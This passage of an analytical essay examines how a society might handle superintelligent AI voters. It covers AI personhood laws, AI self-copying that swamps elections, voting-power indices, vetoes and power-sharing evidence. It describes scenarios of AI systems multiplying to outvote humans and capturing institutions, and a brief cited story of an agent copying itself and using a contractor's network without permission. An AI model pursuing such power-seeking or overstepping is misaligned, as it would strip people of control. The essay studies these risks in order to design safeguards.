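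This policy keeps the decision with humans and lets them proceed in small steps. But A, B and C, however kind, are too capable to live in rough equality with people. Read strictly, Hughes's condition would permanently exclude even a perfectly just superintelligence. The gradual approach also depends on the ability to stop. A parliament can withdraw a licence from a system that breaks its trust, but if it has already admitted many voting systems, it may need their votes to remove any of them.

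### What the law says

Current law excludes AI from the electorate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI is legally an object wherever the law has addressed the question. The paper distinguishes natural persons, such as human beings, whose rights the law recognises because of what they are, from fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates. Companies can own land and go to court but can seldom vote, though firms in the City of London appoint voters for its local elections.

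Every American state reserves statewide elections for adult citizens, so no state would let an AI system vote in one. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to bar AI from legal personhood, and four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota wrote similar exclusions into its definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects. Tennessee's legislature passed its bill in April 2026, by 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The bill excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*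 (2026).

Other proposals have been more detailed. A failed Wisconsin proposal would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities, and would have declared that they aren't conscious. Ohio has considered denying them the legal rights of spouses, managers and property owners. Oklahoma's House approved a bill on AI consciousness by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

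Supporters of banning AI personhood have religious reasons, worry about children, and want humans to stay accountable for harm. Without a ban, a company could try to avoid paying for an accident by blaming its AI system. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that lawmakers should keep their options open. This objection is strongest against declarations that AI isn't conscious, since a legislature can't settle a scientific question by voting on it. It's weaker against a plain ban on personhood, which a later legislature can repeal.

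These laws give human influence only limited protection. An AI system that runs a company can use the company's legal personhood without having its own, and American companies may spend as much as they like on election advertising if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go further and has outlined a plan for "non-human corporations".

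*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Together, these laws tie personhood to species, regardless of ability. Many philosophers object to such a rule because it doesn't explain why species should matter, and it would exclude Emma and C however much they suffered. But the rule includes every human, and a test of ability might exclude all of them.

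## Equal votes when voters can be copied

Suppose the territory's parliament decides not to restrict voting by species and gives C a vote because C is conscious and can suffer. C is then one voter among ten million and one. Some months later, C starts 20 million copies of itself, and they all apply to register. C's existing 20 gigawatts are enough to run them if each needs one kilowatt. The copies would outnumber the people by two to one, and parliament has no obvious reason to turn them away, since every copy shares the qualities for which it gave C a vote.

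This is the copying problem: whoever can duplicate voters cheaply can win any election that gives each voter one vote. Bostrom and Shulman treat it as a forced choice. Once somebody can "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", they write, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The argument has three premises:

1. Companies, parties or AI systems can produce digital minds quickly and in very large numbers.
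2. They can build the minds to support a chosen cause.
3. Each mind has one vote.

If all three are true, elections go to whoever makes the most minds.

Suppose a world of eight billion human voters also has one million AI voters, whose number doubles every month. After 12 months there are 4.1 billion AI voters, about a third of the electorate, and humans can still outvote them by almost two to one. A month later there are 8.2 billion, more than the number of humans. AI voters could decide a close election sooner. If humans split 52 to 48 per cent, the margin is 320 million votes, which the number of AI voters exceeds after nine months. The same split in the territory gives a margin of 400,000, so the initial million AI voters could decide the election there without any doubling.

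Monthly doubling is only an illustration. Software is easy to copy exactly, but each copy needs hardware to run on. Shulman and Bostrom expect the supply of hardware to grow quickly as long as the value of its output covers the cost of making it. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median forecast was that digital minds could match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. This forecast concerns welfare capacity rather than numbers of voters, and the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. Still, five years is about one parliamentary term. The same experts expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade, so the premise about votes may be the last to come true.

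The premise about built-in support is more plausible for some systems than for others. A copy of a selfish system wants power for itself, so it competes with the original. C wants forests and rivers restored, and each copy would want the same ones restored. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying a system with goals of this kind produces a population of identically motivated agents and plenty of data for predicting their behaviour. The copies might drift apart as they had different experiences, but their support would only need to last until the vote.

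The legal scholar Ryan Calo described a similar dilemma some years earlier in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He imagines a self-aware AI that has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". The AI claims a right to copy itself, which is the only way it can reproduce, and its copies demand representation in Congress and eventually the vote. Calo asks whether to take away the right to copy or the right to participate. Bostrom and Shulman's argument doesn't need an AI that seeks these rights for itself, because a political party could have the voters manufactured.

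### Sharing one vote among copies

As one remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest making anyone who creates duplicates share their voting power with them. C and its 20 million copies would have one vote between them, so C would gain no votes by making more. Each copy could still cast its own tiny fraction of the vote, so copies that came to disagree with C could vote against it.

The law would then have to define a copy. *Strange Intelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes two AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, who have a child by blending their own starting parameters and raising the result. Shriya can also duplicate herself, and other parents might take a half-grown mind from a library and vary it. No sharp line separates the duplicate from the child. If the law counted any mind that matched C by 99 per cent as a copy, C could make minds that matched by 98 per cent, changing their taste in music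 while keeping its opinion about rivers.

Some new minds would not be copies of an existing one. B's owners could train a million of them from scratch, all in favour of mining, and each would have a full vote. Parliament could make the new minds split their maker's vote, but a company has no vote to split. Splitting its shareholders' votes instead might leave a small investor with a thousandth of a vote because of something the managers did. Giving new minds no vote would effectively ban AI voters.

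Even exact copies can be hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a story in which an AI agent starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and recruits other companies' models to help. Months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the helpers no longer exist, and it isn't clear whether the agent and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

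Arbel and colleagues propose to handle liability through "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Because each corporation would hold property, the systems running it would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Over time, the corporation should become a stable entity that a court can fine. The proposal wouldn't work well for voting. If each corporation had a vote, a group with one goal could gain votes by splitting into a thousand corporations.

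Vote sharing also becomes harder to defend as copies age. Shriya's duplicate stays at home with a newborn while the original works as a scientist. After ten years they might be two quite different people, each with half a vote because of a choice made before they separated, though the duplicate at least remembers making it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, such as those over a shared reputation. This seems right for new copies, but less so after a decade of separate lives.

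Schwitzgebel notes that an AI person who wanted many duplicates could save money by running them at a hundredth of the normal speed, and he asks whether each would then deserve a hundredth of a vote. Weighting votes by speed would remove the advantage of filling a data centre with slow voters, but it could also let a system that thought a thousand times faster than a human claim a thousand votes.

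### Limits on creating voters

The other way out of the dilemma is to keep votes equal and restrict who can make new voters. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a reactor that turns garden debris into a human baby every few minutes. They argue that societies with such a reactor would probably limit its use, because a few people could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system with children they couldn't support. The law might require a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, or one of a fixed number of permits.

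Requiring a bond for each new mind stops parents who can't pay, but someone who wants to win an election may well be able to afford it. At $10,000 per mind, a million voters would tie up $10 billion. That could be a good price for control over a whole country's land and power, especially if the new minds could earn enough to support themselves.

Permits work better if they limit the total number of new AI voters. Schwitzgebel considers letting every AI person divide once a year, and points out that the AI population could still double annually and grow a thousandfold in a decade. If the territory instead admitted 100,000 AI voters a year, its ten million humans would keep their majority for about a century. But the permit office would then choose a large part of the future electorate. A government that feared losing the next election could give the permits to makers whose AIs supported it.

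Enforcement would be intrusive, because a million minds in a data centre are much easier to hide than a million babies. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports any crime and then discards its memories of the search. Its source code could be public for everyone to check. In the territory, though, A might be the only party able to understand the code.

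They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies. This would deter people from making such copies, since they would add few votes, but it would also punish the copies for their maker's offence.

### Waiting periods

Many countries make immigrants wait before they can become citizens and vote. Schwitzgebel applies this idea to a case in which a wealthy AI person creates a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. He thinks an 18-year wait would be excessive for minds that are already mature, and considers seven years, a typical wait for immigrants. That would keep the duplicates from voting in November, but he expects that the duplication could still cause political chaos after a few election cycles.

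With a seven-year wait, the million voters who double every month would overtake humanity after eight years and one month instead of 13 months. Stone makes the same point about an 18-year wait in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*. In Stone's example, an AI creates 250 million copies of itself and lets them come of age. The copies diverge somewhat but keep similar personalities, and they elect the original as president of the United States even if every human votes against it. Stone adds that other AIs might multiply to oppose such a candidate. That could make the result less one-sided, but human votes would matter no more than before.

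The wait would also be less of a burden for software than for people. An immigrant has to live somewhere for seven years, but a digital mind could spend that time switched off, using no electricity, and be switched back on the morning of the vote. If the law counted only years of experience, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human could complete seven of them in under three days. The law would have to require seven calendar years of continuous running, at a speed high enough to make the wait expensive.

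A waiting period does give parliament warning if every new mind has to register immediately. Parliament can then see seven years ahead how many votes are coming and change the law before they arrive. The wait would need to apply to more than voting. Schwitzgebel points out that a million duplicates could appear the day before a census, or apply for healthcare subsidies and unemployment benefits. If the territory divided a fixed sum equally among its residents, C's 20 million copies would cut each person's payment by two-thirds before any of the copies had voted.

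### Discounts for voters who resemble each other

Parliament could avoid having to decide what a copy is by giving less weight to voters who are very similar. Statisticians make a comparable adjustment when the people in a survey resemble each other. If *n* voters have an average similarity of *s*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group counts as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

votes. A million exact copies count as one vote, and a million unrelated voters count as a million.

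Intermediate levels of similarity cause trouble. At a similarity of only 0.01, a million voters count as 100 votes, and adding more voters cannot raise the total above 100. Human supporters of a party, members of a trade union or people who grew up in the same valley could easily be that similar. A million people who agreed that B should not mine their valley would have less say than 101 people with nothing in common. They could regain their influence by hiding their agreement, but C could hide its copies' similarity far more thoroughly by giving each copy random opinions on everything except rivers.

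The discount could depend on how similar voters' code is instead of how similar their opinions are. Humans who agreed with each other would then keep their full votes, but so would the million minds that B's owners trained separately to favour mining. A discount based on opinions would apply to those minds, but officials would need to know every voter's views, which would end the secret ballot.

### Voting rules that resist false identities

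Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how groups turn preferences into decisions, have examined whether a better way of counting votes could remove the advantage of casting extra votes online, where one person can vote under many names. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) defines three conditions. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter gains by casting extra votes, whether or not these match the voter's first one. It satisfies *participation* if no voter gains by staying away. It is *neutral* if it treats all options alike.

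Conitzer considers rules that ignore voters' names and may use chance. He proves that such a rule meets all three conditions exactly when it works as follows. With some fixed probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every voter prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides.

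Suppose the territory votes on a new mine and sets the probability of a blind pick at 0, making the rule as responsive as possible. The mine loses if all ten million people vote against it, but has a 50 per cent chance if one of them votes for it. With more options, even a unanimous favourite is less likely to win. If the choice is between 40, 38 and 36 gigawatts for households, and everybody's favourite is 40, it can win only if the draw includes it, which happens two times in three. With ten options, a unanimous favourite would win one time in five.

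Under this rule, C's copies would give it no extra power, but C alone could still turn a decision on which every human agreed into a coin toss.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short proof that helps explain why such rules respond so little. The proof covers rules without chance and voters who are never indifferent between two options. Suppose a voter's exact duplicate joins an election and the result changes. The original voter can't prefer the new result, because then they would have gained by voting twice. The duplicate can't prefer the old result, because then it would have done better by staying away. Since the two have the same preferences, the result can't have changed.

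A rule of this kind can therefore take account of which opinions voters hold, but not how many voters hold each one. It treats one vote against ten million the same as one against one. Only chance or a bias towards one option can break the tie, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no neutral rule without chance meets the other two conditions. Their result needs only a weak kind of false-name-proofness, which requires that voters cannot gain by repeating the same vote. The territory could accept a bias and open new mines only by unanimous vote. Adding copies that favoured mining would then not help, but any single voter could stop a mine.

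These results assume that extra votes are free, whereas copies need hardware and power. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) assume that each extra vote has a cost. With two options, their best false-name-proof rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. This large improvement is lost when groups can share the cost of extra votes. The best rule that resists such groups has a relatively low chance of picking the majority's choice, even in a large electorate. Companies that wanted the same mine could form such a group, as could copies that wanted the same river restored.

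The theory also treats every extra vote as manipulation. Not counting a person's second account is fair to that person, but a conscious copy of C may have its own claim to a vote. A rule that ignored the number of copies would ignore that claim, and it would also ignore the number of humans.

### Proof of human identity

States usually guard against false names by checking voters' identities. According to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), 99 per cent of Estonian citizens have a digital identity, and they have been able to vote electronically since 2005. The territory could check each human in person and issue them one credential, so that no AI system could pose as a million people.

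But C's copies aren't posing as anyone, so human credentials wouldn't determine how many votes they should have. A scheme for identifying AI systems would be harder to build. Arbel and colleagues point out that a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. A credential in C's memory would be copied along with C unless something outside C, such as a tamper-proof chip, kept it unique.

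Parliament could accept votes only from people with human credentials, or use the credentials to fill seats guaranteed to humans. Restricting the vote to humans would solve the copying problem but would exclude C. Officials would still know only that each ballot was cast with a human's credential. The voter might have handed the credential to A or followed A's advice.

### Would people accept the same limits?

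All these remedies treat AI voters differently from human ones, which could be ordinary prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom offer two principles for checking this. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status regardless of what they are made of (*substrate non-discrimination*) or how they came to exist (*ontogeny non-discrimination*).

The test is to imagine the same rule applied to humans. Suppose people could duplicate themselves, and a candidate called Maria made a million copies of herself before an election. Shulman and Bostrom expect that countries would change their constitutions to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". If people would accept limits on Maria, they can impose similar limits on C without treating it worse for being a machine.

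That is persuasive about Maria, but humans already add to the electorate by having children, and most people would be appalled by a law that gave members of large families less than a full vote. Children, however, take many years and a lot of work to raise, and often vote against their parents. So the case for restricting C depends on how quickly and easily it can make voters, and how predictably they vote. An AI system whose offspring were as slow to raise and as independent as human children would have a good claim to be exempt. Schwitzgebel considers imposing humanlike costs and delays on AI reproduction for this reason, though he admits that AI persons might find them needlessly restrictive.

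Limits on creating copies do fairly well on the test, because they restrict Maria before the copies exist. A waiting period of a few years is also defensible, since countries already impose one on immigrants. Giving less weight to voters with similar opinions fails, because nobody would accept it for human twins. Restricting the vote to humans also fails, at least if it excludes a mind like Emma, the brain emulation in Bradley and Saad's story.

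The principles don't require identical rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a digital person might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, because somebody could otherwise restart it from a saved copy. They see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. The right to sue seems fairly safe to give to 20 million copies, because protecting one copy from assault takes nothing from the people, whereas each copy's vote makes every other vote count for less.

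In *Personhood in the Intelligence Age*, the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque (2026) argues that personhood depends on what kind of beginning a being had and whether it belongs to a line that a community keeps as its own, not on what it can do or feel. On this view, the copying problem hardly arises, because C was never a candidate for membership. Maria's duplicates would be a harder case, because a machine made them but each remembers a human childhood.

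### Voters built to protect people

Although engineered voters could threaten human interests, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creating a supermajority of digital minds may be one way to protect humans and animals in the long run. These minds would have good lives and want to uphold the protections, including when they design later generations of minds.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to engineer such minds so precisely. Many people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. A child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to choose some set of preferences for an AI system. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind might be free of such conflicts. These are reasonable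 answers to the worry that engineering would wrong the new minds, but they don't address the worry that whoever can build a friendly supermajority can also build a hostile one.

The territory would also need 60 million guardians to hold two-thirds of the votes against the ten million people and C's 20 million copies combined. At a kilowatt each, the guardians would use 60 gigawatts, 50% more than the people use now. If C kept copying itself, the guardians would have to multiply too, so the plan would still need limits on creation. As long as the guardians voted together, human votes could not change the result of an election, so the people would keep their land only because the guardians wanted them to have it.

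## Reserved seats, weighted votes and vetoes

The territory could guarantee people a share of power in its constitution instead of creating 60 million guardians. Suppose its new parliament has 100 seats. A, B and C each fill 26, and the ten million people elect the other 22 members, who for now all vote the same way. Nobody gains seats by making copies, which solves the copying problem. A bill needs 51 votes to pass. The people are a permanent minority, but 22 per cent of the votes sounds like enough to matter.

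### Votes that decide nothing

Those votes give the people no power, even when the AI systems disagree with one another. Each system votes for or against a bill, so at least two of the three always vote the same way, and any two have 52 votes. The bill passes if those two vote for it and fails if they vote against it, because the third system and the people together have only 48 votes.

*Voting power* is how often a voter's choice changes the result, as distinct from how many votes the voter holds. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) credits Lionel Penrose with showing in 1946 that the two need not be proportional. The best-known measure is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who reinvented Penrose's idea in 1965. To calculate it, one lists every way the other voters could split between yes and no, and counts the splits in which this voter's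 choice decides the result. With *n* voters there are 2^(*n* − 1) such splits, so the index, in the form that *Voting in the European Union* gives, is

number of splits in which the voter decides / 2^(*n* − 1)

The three other parties can vote in eight ways, and the people's vote decides the result in none of them, so the people's index is 0. A's vote decides the result whenever B and C disagree, which happens in four of the eight ways the parties other than A can vote, so A's index is 1/2. B and C also have an index of 1/2. The people's index is also 0 under the main rival measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, which counts the orders in which voters could join a coalition.

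Banzhaf used the index to criticize the county board of Nassau, New York. By his account of its rules, three of the six members together held five of the 30 votes but could never change a result.

Instead of adding seats, the territory could keep every party's votes the same and change the number needed to pass a bill.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a bill | Splits, out of eight, in which the people decide |
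|---|---|---|
| 51–52 | Any two AI systems | 0 |
| 53–74 | Any three of the four parties | 3 |
| 75–78 | The three AI systems together | 0 |
| 79–100 | Only all four parties together | 1 |

The people are powerless at a threshold of 51, but raising it to 53 makes them as powerful as each AI system. Raising it from 74 to 75 makes them powerless again, because two systems and the people together have only 74 votes, even though a higher threshold looks like extra protection for minorities. At 79, the people and each system have a veto.

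The index treats every party's vote as a separate coin toss. *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) states this assumption and leaves alliances, which violate it, for later work. A, B and C could easily vote alike on a bill that took land from people and divided it among the three systems. Suppose they vote as a bloc four times in five and independently the rest of the time. With a threshold of 53, the people's chance of deciding a vote falls from 37.5 per cent to 7.5 per cent. With a threshold of 79, it rises from 12.5 per cent to 42.5 per cent, because the three systems more often all vote in favour and leave the decision to the people. If the systems always voted alike, the people could affect the outcome only where they had a veto.

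Seats without voting power may still have some use, because the 22 members could question the systems in public and read bills before they passed. But a constitution that promised people 22 per cent of the votes would give them much less power than it appeared to.

### What a veto can protect

A veto's value depends on what happens when people use it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which one party, the agenda setter, makes the only proposal, and voters can only accept it or keep the existing policy.

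A number from 0 to 1 represents the share of a mountain range that is open to mining. The people want 0.3, because they use metal but also value the mountains, and they dislike an increase from 0.3 as much as an equal decrease. B wants 1, and only B can make a proposal.

If the existing share is 0.3, the people refuse any increase and the share stays the same. If the range is closed, with a share of 0, B can propose 0.6, and the people have no reason to refuse because 0.6 is as far from 0.3 as 0 is. In the model, indifferent voters say yes, but even if they did not, B could win them over by proposing slightly less than 0.6. In general, if the existing share *q* is below 0.3, B obtains 0.6 − *q*, so an existing share of 0.1 leads to 0.5 and 0.2 leads to 0.4.

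If a careless government has already opened 0.8 of the range, the people can stop B from getting 0.9 but can't return to 0.3, because B won't propose it. A right to make proposals would help them if they were starting from 0, since they could propose 0.3 and B would accept because some mining is better for it than none. It wouldn't help them starting from 0.8, because B would veto a return to 0.3.

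The original application was to school budgets. Officials who want to spend as much as possible ask voters to approve a budget, and voters may have to choose between too much spending and no schools. Romer and Rosenthal found, oddly, that most voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without their approval, because the schools could then stay open even if voters rejected the budget.

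In a later test, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared Oregon school budgets before and after a 1987 change in the law (*The twilight of the setter*). Until 1987, a failed vote often left a district with little or no money from its operating levy. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose vote failed could at least spend what it had spent the year before. This made it much harder for officials to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with something worse.

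The territory's energy law could make the same difference. If every electricity allocation lapses in December unless parliament renews it, people who veto an unfair renewal will lose their own supply. Their veto protects their 40 gigawatts only if last year's allocation continues by default.

A veto also cannot stop changes that need no vote. B could pump groundwater from its own land until the wells on the people's land ran dry. The systems could also build power stations for themselves, leaving the people with the same 40 gigawatts but a shrinking share of the total. Much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would happen through purchases, investments and new habits that no parliament votes on.

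### Proposals that people cannot judge

In the mining example, the people know exactly what B is offering, but they would be less sure about the 60,000-page power contract. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a veto holder who may be unable to evaluate a proposal but knows that the proposer chose it from several possibilities.

In their main example, a policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the veto holder, and a refusal leaves both with 0. The values of *x* are random, with an average of 1, so a typical policy benefits both sides equally. But a proposer who is sure that nobody can check will choose the policy with the highest *x*. If there are *K* policies to choose from, the highest *x* is on average

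1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*

With three policies this comes to 1.83, which leaves the veto holder 0.17, so it's worth saying yes. With four it comes to 2.08, so the veto holder loses 0.08 on average and it is rational to refuse everything. A superintelligent system might have thousands of workable contracts to choose from.

A small chance that the veto holder can evaluate a proposal improves the proposals much more than it improves the outcome. Suppose there are eight policies and the veto holder can evaluate the proposal one time in four. The proposer then offers something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time, because a bad proposal might be detected. But a veto holder who can't evaluate the proposal still approves it only about 17 per cent of the time, so only 34 per cent of proposals pass overall. On average the proposer gets 0.58 and the veto holder 0.10. Choosing a policy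 at random would give them 0.90 and 1.03.

A lottery would work less well for A's contract, because A would write all the contracts in the draw. Ali and colleagues find that both sides can gain when the veto holder is more likely to understand the proposal, which gives even a selfish A some reason to help people find competent advisers. Relying on A itself for advice would be risky. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) study a proposer who also chooses what evidence the veto holder sees. They find that the proposer gains by revealing only part of the truth when the two sides' interests are likely to differ enough.

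Without a veto, people could lose even more to a clever agenda setter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the agenda setter prefers in that order. The existing policy is *z*. Three voters decide by majority, and from best to worst they rank the policies as follows:

- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
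- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

All three prefer *z* to *w*. But with three rounds of voting, the agenda setter can propose *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and win each round by two to one. Voters 1 and 3 vote for *y* because they foresee that rejecting it would eventually lead to *x*, which they like even less than *w*. If any one of the three had a veto, that voter could reject every proposal and keep *z*.

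The paper proves that an agenda setter with enough rounds gets its favourite policy in a wide range of problems, including any in which no voter has a veto and the agenda setter can add side payments to its proposals. The result requires a single agenda setter and a deadline. The agenda setter has much less power when talks can continue indefinitely. The people might therefore benefit from a rule that let A, B, C and the human members take turns making proposals, though A might be able to plan around a predictable order.

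### Different forms of guarantee

The people's veto could take the form of a *double majority*, a rule under which a bill passes only if it has enough support in each of two groups. Northern Ireland's Assembly has two versions, meant to protect both Irish nationalists, who want to join the Republic of Ireland, and British unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom. The stricter version requires a majority of each group, while the looser one requires 60 per cent of all votes and 40 per cent of each group. If the human members no longer voted as a bloc, the systems would need the votes of 12 of the 22 under the stricter rule and 9 under the looser one. Under either rule, A could concentrate on the human members who were easiest to persuade.

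A second chamber elected only by humans would have a similar veto, but it could also draft its own bills and have its own staff and committees. Because it would work at human speed, the AI systems would have a strong reason to settle as much as possible through private contracts, which don't need a bill.

To limit the delays, the constitution could give people a veto only on certain *reserved subjects*. *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) calls this a restrictive veto, and calls a veto that covers any subject permissive. North Macedonia's restrictive veto covers culture, language, education, symbols, local finances and a few other matters. McCulloch cites the political scientist Florian Bieber's warning that such lists can leave out economic policy or infrastructure, which may affect a minority just as deeply. The territory's power contract would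 probably count as infrastructure. AI systems would also keep creating subjects that nobody had thought of when the list was drafted.

*Entrenched rights* cannot be removed by an ordinary vote, so they would protect people even if their members lost every vote in parliament. The constitution might guarantee people 40 gigawatts and clean water, and a court would strike down any law that took these away. Unlike a veto, such a right could also apply where there was no vote, since the court could order B to stop pumping.

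Somebody would still need to notice the breach and prove it, and the judges would need to understand the evidence without relying on B to explain it. The guarantee also depends on the rule for amending the constitution. If 51 votes are enough to amend it, two systems can repeal the guarantee. If repealing the guarantee requires human consent but changing the amendment rule does not, they can change the rule first and then repeal the guarantee.

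### Belgium, Bosnia and Northern Ireland

Several divided countries have guaranteed their groups a share of power, which political scientists call *power sharing*. In Belgium, three-quarters of the Dutch-speaking or French-speaking members of parliament can send a bill to the cabinet for revision by declaring that it would gravely damage relations between the two communities. According to McCulloch, members had used this "alarm bell" only twice by 2017. They may have had little need for it because the communities run their own schools and cultural policy.

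Belgium's worst deadlocks have come while parties were trying to form a government, before any bill reached parliament. After the June 2010 election, this took them 541 days. But the outgoing government kept public services running during the negotiations, and the country has stayed democratic and has not broken up since it began these reforms in 1970.

Bosnia adopted its system in the agreement that ended the war of 1992 to 1995. A majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house can declare a bill destructive of their people's vital interests. A committee then has five days to find a compromise, and if it fails, the Constitutional Court decides. McCulloch counts nine issues that went to the courts between 1996 and 2013, and in four of them the judges agreed that a vital interest was at stake. Bosnian politicians have more often used a separate veto that belongs to the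 country's two regions. The peace has held for three decades, but constitutional reform is close to impossible. All the parties think the veto rules should change but can't agree how.

Northern Ireland's power-sharing agreement of 1998 followed 30 years of conflict that killed more than 3,500 people. Any 30 of the Assembly's 108 members could sign a "petition of concern" about any proposal, which would then need the support of both unionists and nationalists to pass. Members submitted seven petitions between 1998 and 2003, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 118 between 2011 and 2016.

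These numbers overstate the surge in petitions, because members could submit one against each clause or amendment of a bill. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) submitted 46 on a single welfare bill. Still, the number of topics rose from 21 to 33 between the last two periods. McCulloch judges that about 70 per cent of the topics in the last period concerned vital interests such as language or education. She classes 18 per cent as questionable, a category that includes petitions that shielded parties' own members from investigation.

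The DUP had also become the only party with more than 30 seats, so it could submit petitions alone. McCulloch argues that a veto on any subject can work well if more than one party is needed to use it and those parties have to explain what harm they fear. In the territory, such a rule would prevent a single human party, which A might have captured, from blocking everything.

The petitions didn't stop the Assembly from making laws. McCulloch cites a comparison with the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto but passed only eight more laws over the same period. The larger failures came when the government itself collapsed. Its institutions were out of action from 2002 to 2007, from 2017 to 2020, and again until early 2024. The First Minister and deputy First Minister can hold office only together, so either side can bring down the government by walking out. During these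 collapses, civil servants and ministers in London ran Northern Ireland. If people walked out of the territory's government, A, B and C would probably keep things running.

### Evidence from many countries

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) examined whether power sharing helped democracies survive between 1975 and 2015, using data on institutions in 180 countries. It distinguished three kinds of power sharing. *Inclusive* institutions give groups reserved offices or vetoes, *dispersive* ones such as federalism divide power between regions, and *constraining* ones such as independent courts and protected rights limit what anyone in power can do.

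Constraining institutions helped democracies survive whether or not they had recently had a civil war. Inclusive institutions helped only in countries where a civil war had ended in the previous ten years, and dispersive institutions tended to make those countries less stable. These results favour entrenched rights over reserved seats and vetoes, at least in peaceful countries.

Juon and Bochsler (2022), in *The two faces of power-sharing*, studied 138 multi-ethnic countries from 1945 to 2016 and separated power-sharing rules that name groups from those that don't. Quotas and vetoes for named groups had mixed or negative effects on how democratic a country was. More flexible rules, such as proportional elections and requiring large majorities to pass laws, had strong positive effects. In the territory's parliament, a threshold of 79 votes would be a flexible rule, because it would give people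 a veto without naming them. But if a fourth AI system joined and took some of the people's 22 seats, they might lose the veto without anyone voting to abolish it. *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* (2026) disputes the distinction between the two types of rules and calls for more systematic research on particular institutions.

Studies of civil war give a different picture of federalism. *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence* (Yılmaz, 2007) found that 77 of the 144 civil wars that had ended since 1945 had resumed by the end of 2004. Decentralisation was the only institution in the study that reduced the risk of a relapse, while veto rights increased that risk. These findings don't flatly contradict those of Graham and colleagues, because a country can stay at peace after its democracy has collapsed. But the mixed evidence makes it hard to recommend or reject self-governing human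 regions.

Many countries adopt these rules because they are already in trouble, which can make a useful rule look harmful. Both of the large studies of democracy use statistical methods to reduce this problem, but such methods can't remove it entirely. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) found that formal power-sharing rules affect the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by getting groups to share power in practice. A constitution that gave people seats would therefore do little good if A, B and C made the real decisions elsewhere.

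Unlike in the territory, the groups in all these countries consisted of humans with similar abilities, and most could fight, strike or leave if the others cheated them. Their experience is therefore better evidence of how guarantees work among rough equals than of whether guarantees could protect a much weaker party.

### The charge of entrenched privilege

Group vetoes have an ugly history. The American politician John C. Calhoun gave the classic argument for them in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, the year after his death. He argued that a numerical majority will use the government to exploit everyone else, so the government should act only with a *concurrent majority*, meaning the consent of each major interest in the country. He most wanted to protect the interest of the slave-owning South, and enslaved people would have had no veto or vote under his system.

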